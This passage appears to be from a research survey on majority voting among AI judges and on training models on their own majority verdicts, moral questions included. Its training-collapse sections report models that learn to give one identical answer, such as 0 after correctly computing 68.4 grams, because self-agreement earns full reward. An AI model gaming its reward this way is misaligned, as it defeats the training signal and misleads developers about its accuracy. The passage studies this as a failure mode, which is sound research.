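Approving a wrong act is often worse than refusing a permissible one, so a panel can require more votes for approval. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyses rules that approve a proposal if at least k of n models approve it. Shared errors can change the best value of k.

Suppose that five models vote on acts, half of which are wrong. Wrongly approving an act costs 4 and wrongly refusing one costs 1. Each model approves 80 percent of permissible acts, independently of the others, and 30 percent of wrong ones. The average cost per act is then

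½ × (share of permissible acts refused) + ½ × 4 × (share of wrong acts approved).

The table compares two versions of the panel. In one, the models also err independently on wrong acts. In the other, a fifth of the wrong acts have a misleading feature. Each model approves these with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.15, so it again approves 30 percent of wrong acts on average.

| Approvals required | Permissible acts approved | Wrong acts approved, independent errors | Average cost | Wrong acts approved, shared errors | Average cost |
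|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 0.355 | 22.0% | 0.468 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 3.1% | 0.193 | 18.5% | 0.502 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.2% | 0.341 | 11.8% | 0.572 |

Requiring a fourth approval nearly halves the loss when the models' errors are independent, but increases it when errors are shared, because the panel rejects many permissible acts and still approves most of the misleading acts, on which the models err together. With shared errors, even the best threshold is only slightly better than refusing everything, which would give a loss of 0.5.

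In the panel with shared errors, unanimous approval is also weaker evidence that an act is permissible than a 4 to 1 vote to approve it. All five models approve 32.8 percent of permissible acts and 11.8 percent of wrong ones, which gives odds of 2.8 to 1 that such an act is permissible. Exactly four approve 41.0 percent of permissible acts and 6.7 percent of wrong ones, which gives odds of 6.1 to 1. Li and Hai show that this can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

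Li and Hai tested their method on 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, marked mathematics solutions, reviewed code and separated true answers from popular misconceptions. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and measured losses on the other half, weighting the two kinds of mistake in several different ratios. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 for a simple majority, 52.50 with thresholds that accounted for the weights but assumed independence, and 50.77 with thresholds that also accounted for dependence.

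About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering costs. Accounting for dependence changed the choice of threshold in 41 percent of cases but added little to the improvement, perhaps because dependence was similar overall on good and bad cases. Between open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones, although the gap could be larger for individual pairs.

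All of these estimates came from labelled cases. Someone without labels can still make the moral judgment that wrongly approving a harmful act is four times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, and therefore require a larger majority for approval. But they can't tell which half of the table above describes their panel, so they don't know whether the stricter rule will help.

### Looking for voters who err differently

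Adding a voter that makes different mistakes would help more than any reweighting of voters that make the same ones, but such voters are hard to find among current models. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four OpenAI models to find the step at which an AI agent's task had gone wrong, and concluded that these judges amounted to two lineages with different biases. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. In such a panel, the result may depend on how many judges come from each lineage.

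Changing the type of judge may not make up for shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. In 73 of the 84 cases where one decision model was confidently wrong, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer. On a set of health questions, language models repeated another decision model's errors 55.8 percent of the time, compared with the 27.5 percent expected from independent judges.

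Some of this similarity doesn't come from shared knowledge. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models random 32-character strings and made them choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet the answers of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35. This measure discounts a general tendency to choose one letter, so the models must have responded similarly to particular strings.

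People are the most obvious source of different errors, and comparing models with them can expose a bias that the models share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four AI judges assessed whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and using more judges did not make the verdicts more valid. This result is small and exploratory, since the study used only 50 items and the two clinicians agreed on 74 percent of them. But neither averaging nor balanced wordings would remove a leniency that all the judges share.

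### Polling for the truth

Besides a verdict, models can give their confidence and predict how other models will vote. Some voting rules are designed to use this information to find the right answer when the majority is wrong.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested such rules on five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The paper's abstract counts five benchmarks, but the voting results cover four sets of yes-or-no questions. They are 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 questions each on general facts, common sense and events that happened after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times, and a panel of all five cast 125 votes. The researchers compared five rules:

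- the ordinary majority;
- the single most confident answer;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular each voter expected its answer to be;
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the voters predicted.

The last rule picks the answer that gets more votes than voters predicted on average. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80 percent wrongly say yes and expect 95 percent to agree. The other 20 percent know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that most people don't, so they expect 80 percent to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent. "Yes" gets only 80 percent, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

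The rule can select a correct minority verdict on the nurse's lie only if some voters identify that verdict and predict that most others will get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among models. The models were much better at predicting how the panel would vote than at judging whether the panel was right, and their stated confidence tracked agreement about as closely as it tracked accuracy.

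No rule consistently beat a single answer. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, are typical in how little the rules changed:

| Questions | One answer | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 25.4% |
| General facts | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Common sense | 75.6% | 77.1% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
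| Future events | 51.8% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 52.0% |

This is good evidence against large gains but weaker evidence against small ones, since each accuracy figure is based on 100 questions and is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The forecasting questions are also a poor test of voting because the models were right only about half the time, and Condorcet's theorem predicts a gain from voting only when voters do better than chance.

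The commonsense results for the other models are harder to interpret. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell from 62.5 percent for one answer to 38.9 percent for the majority. A fall that large would require many questions on which the model only narrowly favoured the wrong answer. The winning answer should then have changed often when the researchers changed the sampling temperature, but it changed only 1.5 percent of the time on the commonsense questions. The two accuracy figures may therefore not be comparable.

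Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that repeated sampling succeeds in mathematics because a separate check can filter out wrong answers. But self-consistency improved PaLM's mathematics scores without such a check, so that can't be the whole explanation. Voting in arithmetic also benefits from wrong answers being scattered, which can't happen on yes-or-no questions.

Agreement among answers is still some evidence that the majority is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from the GPQA Diamond science test and a mathematics competition. In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority was more likely to be right when more of the answers agreed. But the rank correlations between agreement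 and correctness were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

The same level of agreement also went with different error rates in different models. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority was wrong 48 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 28 percent. In a smaller test with ten answers per question, it was 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, the more consistent of the two. Finding out how often a given model is wrong at 80 percent agreement on a given kind of question therefore requires an answer key.

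Early agreement among votes can be used to decide when to stop sampling, even if the correct answer is unknown. Ding found that stopping as soon as a consensus emerged reduced the number of samples by 60 percent without increasing the majority's error rate. Early agreement predicts the result of the full vote well, even where it is a poor guide to whether that result is right.

### Letting the models talk

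Discussion can spread the voters' reasons, which a vote discards. One model may point out that the dying patient had asked the staff to be honest with him, and the others may then change their verdicts. But a model may also change its verdict merely because another model disagrees.

Suppose three models each find the correct verdict with probability 0.6, independently. A majority vote without discussion is right with probability 0.648. If the models discuss the question first and two of them adopt the first speaker's view, the probability falls to 0.6. If instead any model that has found the correct verdict can convince the others, the group fails only when all three miss it, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. Both kinds of discussion end in a 3 to 0 vote, so the tally doesn't show which kind took place.

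On moral questions, discussion can also shift the whole group's judgment. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs or groups of three. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Over six rounds, the copies gave their reasons, tried to reach a shared judgment and rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable an act was. Each then gave a final rating in private.

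The groups were more willing than single models to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 1.8 on these personal dilemmas, but made no significant difference on dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. All six models showed the shift, though for GPT-4.1 it was statistically clear only in groups of three.

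The members of each group were copies of the same model, so they brought no new knowledge or training to the discussion, but it still moved them away from the verdict the model usually gave alone. The six rounds also gave the models more time to reason than a single answer did, which may explain part of the change.

Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian might welcome it, but someone who thinks it wrong to use one person as a means to save others would not. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences. That explanation doesn't fit all the models, because groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with the worst overall outcomes.

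Researchers can check whether a group is moving toward the truth when it discusses factual claims. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) revised their confidence in a claim after receiving another's opinion. The claims included common falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Dhayalkar then used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 models exchanging opinions for 30 rounds.

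For four of the eight models, populations became confident in the false claims, whatever network connected their members. A small tendency to agree is enough to cause this. If average confidence in a falsehood starts at 30 percent and rises by 2 points per round, it reaches 90 percent after 30 rounds. Groups of 12 real models behaved similarly. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B ended with 73 percent confidence in false claims, and groups of Gemma-3-4B with 79 percent.

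Other models did better. Llama-3.1-8B groups ended at 14 percent, and in the simulations Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2 rejected the false claims while keeping high confidence in true ones. So discussion can move a group in either direction, depending on the model's tendencies. The messages followed fixed templates, so the study tests how models react to opinions better than it tests how they react to arguments. Larger models may also behave differently.

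Dhayalkar could tell the good discussions from the bad ones because he knew which claims were true. With moral verdicts, an investigator could record each model's vote before and after the discussion. Comparing the votes would reveal any shift, but not whether it was toward the correct verdict.

### Auditing reasons instead of counting answers

A different use of the models' reasons is to have an auditor compare them. AgentAuditor, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, works in three steps:

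1. It splits each written solution into short steps and merges steps that mean the same, which produces a tree.
2. Where the tree branches, it shows an auditor model the shared steps before the split and the first few steps of each branch.
3. The auditor picks the branch with the better support and continues to the next split, until it reaches an answer.

Across four systems of cooperating models and four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, average accuracy was 56.3 percent with majority voting and 59.5 percent with the auditor. A judge that compared whole solutions scored 55.8 percent, so the benefit seems to come from focusing on the point of disagreement. When the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, the auditor found the right answer in 65 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics and 82 percent on a set of competition problems. The overall gain is much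 smaller because such cases are a minority and the auditor can also overturn correct majorities.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of branches with known outcomes to teach it not to favour a branch because it was popular. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

An auditor can check parts of a moral argument in the same way. It could find that one answer about the nurse misstates what the patient had asked for, or that a model applies a principle to one case but not to a similar one. But two answers may agree on every fact and differ only on whether a dying patient's comfort outweighs his claim to the truth. Checking the logic won't settle that, and an auditor with the same leanings as the voters would probably choose the same branch. If no voter has considered the right reason, the tree won't contain it.

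### Sending cases to someone else

An evaluator can use disagreement among the models to decide which verdicts to check. The obvious policy is to accept unanimous verdicts and, when the models split, to ask a person or look for outside evidence. But when every model makes the same error, the verdict is unanimous, so the evaluator accepts it without checking.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how much this policy misses. Three small models from different developers judged whether factual claims were true. Half of the claims were true, and the researchers had changed a number or a name in the other half. To check a claim, they showed the same models a trusted reference.

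| Policy | False numbers accepted | True claims accepted | False names accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no checks | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Check split votes only | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Check every accepted claim | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Checking split votes helped considerably, leaving only the 20.1 percent of false numbers that all three models had accepted. Among false claims that a stronger model could detect, unanimous mistakes were about three times as common for numbers, and 18 times as common for names, as they would be if the models' errors were independent. Checking every accepted claim removed these mistakes. For numbers, this took roughly half as much work as checking every claim, and for names it took less.

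These results are a best case, because the references directly contradicted the false claims. When a crude search engine replaced the trusted references in a test on scientific claims, checking accepted claims cut false acceptances from 21.1 to 1.6 percent, but it also cut true acceptances from 59.5 to 29.5 percent. Zhou and Lin also offer a test for when a panel's agreement is too risky to trust, but it requires a sample of labelled claims.

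*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the paper by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, suggests that agreement may be a sign that a question needs checking. Treating it that way makes sense for questions where people already suspect a shared bias, such as a tendency to side with whoever tells the story. It would be a mistake as a general rule, because Ding found that agreement usually makes an answer somewhat more likely to be right.

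Reviewing only disagreements would leave most moral verdicts unexamined. Madur's five models, for example, were unanimous on 79 of 100 scenarios. An evaluator could instead choose cases by their stakes, such as by reviewing every verdict that permits serious harm, even if the panel was unanimous. They could also review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If at least 5 percent of those were wrong, a sample of 60 would have a more than 95 percent chance of including at least one error.

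That calculation assumes that the reviewers can recognise errors. They can check the facts of a case against records and a nurse's duties against a professional code, but they have no trusted reference for judging whether her lie was wrong. Reviewers who share the models' bias will approve the same mistakes. It therefore makes sense to include reviewers who are likely to see the case differently, such as people who have been lied to while seriously ill, and to ask them for reasons as well as verdicts.

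## What does a model trained on majority moral verdicts learn?

Majority verdicts that nobody reviews can still become training labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect moral questions with fixed options.
2. Sample one model many times on each question, or ask every member of a panel.
3. Keep the verdict with the most votes as the question's label.
4. Train a student on the labels. The student may be a new model or the one that cast the votes.

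Developers usually carry out the last step in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to make each label more likely. In reinforcement learning, the student answers each question repeatedly. Here, each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

### What voting does to the labels

In this example, a model labels 1,000 moral questions with two options each. Its competence is 0.8 on 700 of them and 0.3 on the other 300. The table shows the expected number of wrong labels.

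| Votes per question | Wrong, 700 easier questions | Wrong, 300 harder questions | Wrong in total | Correct labels left in the harder group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 210 | 350 | 90 |
| 9 | 14 | 270 | 284 | 30 |
| 25 | 0 | 295 | 295 | 5 |
| Very many | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

A very large vote removes all 140 errors on the easier questions but adds 90 on the harder ones, where the correct answer falls from 30 percent of the labels to none. A majority of nine votes makes slightly fewer errors than a very large vote, because it removes most of the errors on the easier questions and still gets some of the harder ones right by chance.

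Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error. On a two-option question, the probability that the label is wrong is

B + (1 − 2B)V.

B is 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the probability that the vote misses the modal answer. More votes shrink V but leave B unchanged. When B is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − V, so the label can be correct only when sampling noise makes the vote miss the modal answer. The paper concludes that B is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, because a wrong answer that wins decisively looks reliable. Its proposed training method therefore addresses only V, by updating the model more cautiously on questions with close votes.

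### What training does with the labels

Now suppose the student is flexible enough to learn a separate answer to every question, and the developer trains it on many single samples per question instead of one winning verdict. If a share q of a question's labels are "wrong", fine-tuning minimises

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s),

where s is the student's probability of answering "wrong". The minimum is at s = q, so the student learns to reproduce the proportions in its labels. Trained on all 25 verdicts about the nurse's lie, it answers "wrong" with probability 0.64. Trained only on the winning verdict, it answers "wrong" almost every time. At temperature zero, both students say "wrong".

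The same holds for the 1,000 questions. At temperature zero, a student trained on many single samples and a student trained on very large votes are right on the same 700. If they instead sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, the first is right 65 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. Voting makes the labels less noisy and the student more certain, but it doesn't change the student's most likely verdicts.

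On the 300 harder questions, the added certainty does harm. A student trained on single samples still answers correctly 30 percent of the time, so someone who sampled it repeatedly would see disagreement and might check the answer. But a student trained on winning verdicts never answers correctly, and all its samples would vote for the same wrong answer.

### When voting does change the verdicts

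Voting matters more when the developer can use only one label per question. A student that memorised single-sample labels would copy about 350 errors, while one that memorised the winners of nine-sample votes would copy 284.

Real students also generalise across questions, which can cancel some label errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured this on mathematics problems by comparing the direction in which different labels push a model's parameters with the direction in which the true answers push them. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one, though sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1. These results are for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters:

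| Source of the labels | Wrong rewards | Match with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| One randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| True answers, a fifth of rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, a fifth of rewards reversed by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |

The shared rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. Voting removed more than half of the wrong rewards but improved the direction of the parameter update only slightly. Whether the errors followed a rule mattered far more than their number, because unrelated errors push the parameters in different directions and cancel, while errors that follow a rule add up.

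This is a problem for moral labels, because many of their errors probably follow rules. A model that condemns every comforting lie, or sides with whoever tells the story, repeats the same mistake across many questions. The paper predicts that self-generated labels will fail on widely held misconceptions.

A panel can also teach the student a verdict that one of its members usually would not give. Suppose model A answers "wrong" with probability 0.3, and models B and C each do so with probability 0.8. If each model votes once, the majority label is "wrong" about 74 percent of the time. But a student trained on all three models' separate answers would also lean toward "wrong", with probability 0.63, so the change from A's usual verdict comes from adding other models rather than from taking the majority. Such changes may be rare because models share many moral leanings, and they were rare among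 Madur's five models.

Finally, a student may learn a principle from easier questions and apply it to harder ones, even where the labels contradict it. The classic evidence that students can outdo their labels is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a far weaker model and found that it outperformed that model on language tasks. Large votes could make this correction less likely. Single-sample labels are correct, and so agree with the principle, on 90 of the 300 harder questions, whereas labels from a very large vote contradict it on all 300.

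### Training a model on its own majority answers

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the separate teacher. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without using the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the samples that match it. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 64 samples, so it had learned more than its first set of majority answers.

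One reason for this success is that a wrong label can still give most samples the correct reward, which can't happen on moral questions with two options. At the start of training, only 37 percent of the AIME labels were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer is 4 and 10 percent of samples give it, while 17 percent give 7 and the rest are scattered among other answers. The label is then 7, so training rewards the samples that answered 7 and fails to reward those that answered 4. The other 73 percent are wrong and correctly earn nothing. With two options, every sample gives either the correct answer or the wrong one chosen as the label, so every reward is wrong.

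The gains were much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Across six models, accuracy changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points, compared with gains of 7.0 to 40.3 points on MATH-500. The number of options may not fully explain the difference, because the science questions also require specialist knowledge.

Some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3 percent of the medium ones, which suggests that difficulty was not the obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, near the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its accuracy was 71.2 percent and its responses averaged 624 tokens. A model that gives a one-word moral verdict has little room to improve in this way.

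Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on many individual questions falls. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through training, using three small models and two mathematics benchmarks. The models already solved 44.5 percent of the problems reliably. They learned to solve another 0.7 percent and lost accuracy on 21.6 percent. The losses varied widely between models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy on 53.8 percent of the problems even though its average rose, while the stronger Qwen3-4B lost accuracy on only 0.8 percent.

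*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports a more encouraging result. Of 66 difficult problems that a model's majority initially got wrong, it got 13 right after 20 training steps. The results probably differ because these 66 problems weren't in the training set, whereas Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the problems they tracked. A wrong label can entrench the error on that question even while training as a whole improves performance on other questions.

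In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report an extreme test that fits this explanation. They trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps the labels for those problems were still wrong, but accuracy on other competition problems had improved. A sound method learned on one mathematics problem is useful on the next, and a bias learned on moral questions could spread in the same way.

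Training on true labels still helped more than training on majority labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, majority labels raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from true labels. But they raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from true labels. So the student trained on majority labels mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer that a vote would already have given.

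### Repeated rounds

A developer can make the student the next teacher and repeat the procedure. Suppose that in each round the student trains on many labels per question, each the winner of a fresh three-sample vote, and learns to reproduce their proportions exactly. Nothing carries over from one question to another. The 1,000 questions then develop like this:

| Rounds completed | Competence, easier questions | Competence, harder questions | Average |
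|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 12.0% | 71.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 4.0% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 0.5% | 70.1% |

Repeated rounds of small votes therefore give the same result as one very large vote. Similarly, He and colleagues prove that a model trained with reinforcement learning converges on always giving its initial majority answer if that answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely. One round can multiply the odds of that answer by at most exp(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous model. If each round doubles the odds, a wrong answer that starts in 70 percent of samples appears in 98.7 percent after five rounds.

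In real training, the answer that wins the vote can change. Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong more often by the end of training, or never solved. The correct answer to these problems won about 58 percent of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the model rarely recovered.

Longer training can make a model's answers stop depending on the question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that training on majority answers at first improved a mathematics model about as fast as training on correct ones. On a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. Their explanation is that a model that always gives the same answer always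 agrees with itself, and so earns the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all of the model's samples agreed on them.

In a moral version of this collapse, the student would answer "wrong" to every question. Asking about both an act and refraining from it would reveal the problem without an answer key, because the student would call both wrong. A milder drift, such as a growing tendency to condemn comforting lies, would be harder to detect because the verdicts would still vary from case to case.

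The collapse depends partly on how much data the model trains on. He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on sets of different sizes and saw collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. They suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much. If so, a small set is little help to someone who wants to train a model's moral judgment in general. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before accuracy falls, but knowing when to stop requires questions with known answers.

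A model can become overconfident without collapsing completely. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority answers with training on correct ones, using Qwen2.5-7B and AIME problems. Agreement among the model's sampled answers rose much faster with majority answers, but accuracy didn't rise to match. After such training, high agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the same agreement would have been before.

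### The missing experiment on moral labels

Experiments that train a model on majority moral verdicts are hard to find. A related early experiment is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model chose the better of two responses according to a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16 for each comparison. Training on these choices averaged over the principles, but not over repeated votes on one question. *ConsistRM* (2026) comes closer to voting. It trains a model to judge responses, using the model's own preferences and favouring those that agree across samples and with earlier rounds. These preferences can involve values, but they aren't verdicts on moral questions.

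The nearest experiment on explicitly moral labels is in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which used four open-weight models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. Its method searches for the set of labels that fit together best, rather than counting votes. Labels fit together when the model can predict each one from all the others and no two contradict each other. The method then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

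On 2,024 everyday judgments from the Norm Bank collection, the labels matched human ones at least 81 percent of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied by question type. For Llama-3.1-8B, the match rose from 65 to 86 percent on commonsense morality, but only from 52 to 60 percent on questions about which outcome is more pleasant.

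These results show that a model can supply useful moral labels without human help, at least where people agree. The ETHICS benchmark excludes ambiguous items, so it provides little evidence about contested questions. The method may also be especially prone to errors that follow a rule. For example, labels that condemn every comforting lie fit together very well because each one helps to predict the rest.

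Researchers could test what a model learns from majority verdicts without settling any moral question. They could train one copy of a model on many single verdicts per question and another on only the winning verdict, then ask both copies new questions. They could measure how often each copy's samples disagree, how often its verdict changes when the options are reversed, and whether known biases, such as siding with the narrator, grow stronger. If the copies gave the same verdicts at temperature zero and differed only in certainty, the argument about flexible students would hold for moral questions too.

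### Keeping the vote shares

Developers can avoid the extra certainty by training the student on the full vote tally. The student then treats the nurse's lie differently from a question with a 25 to 0 vote. Users can still ask for the most likely verdict, and they lose nothing by doing so on the 700 easier questions.

Training the student on vote shares also makes it easier to correct later. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the student sometimes gives it. A student that still gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time has a 0.94 probability of giving it at least once in eight samples. If that share has fallen to 1.3 percent, the probability is about 0.10.

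*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) compared ordinary training on majority answers with a variant that encourages varied answers. After 200 steps, the share of problems on which at least 95 percent of samples gave the same answer was 72 percentage points lower with the variant. The variant's individual answers were less accurate, but a set of 32 samples was more likely to include a correct one. The accuracy of the majority vote didn't clearly change.

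To preserve minority answers, training has to use each answer's share of the samples as a target for the student's probabilities, not as a reward. Some of the methods that He and colleagues survey reward each answer by the share of samples that agree with it, which pushes the student toward always giving the majority answer. With a 70 to 30 split, a student that does so earns an average reward of 0.70, while one that keeps the split earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

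Lin and colleagues protect minority answers more directly, by giving a small reward to losing answers that get at least a quarter of the votes. Together with two other safeguards, this raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 5.1 points over ordinary training on majority answers. But the protection applies only while the winning answer keeps changing between updates. With 64 samples and a 70 to 30 split, the winning answer almost never changes, so the correct answers to the 300 harder questions would get no protection.

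A verdict's share of the votes can differ from the probability that it is right, even when the share is carefully preserved. On those 300 questions, the wrong answer gets 70 percent of the votes. The shares may also contain little information, because many recent models give the same moral verdict on nearly every sample. Collecting votes under balanced wordings, or from several models, would make the shares more informative.

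If the aim is to represent moral disagreement among people, the shares should come from people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that guiding models with profiles of the values people mention when they judge dilemmas improved the match between the models' spread of verdicts and the human one by 64.3 percent. *MS-TTRL* (2026) examines a related problem in reasoning tasks with several valid solutions, where rewarding only the most common solution conflicts with keeping the others. If "wrong" and "permissible" are both reasonable verdicts on the nurse's lie, training on only the winning label teaches the student that the other verdict is unreasonable.
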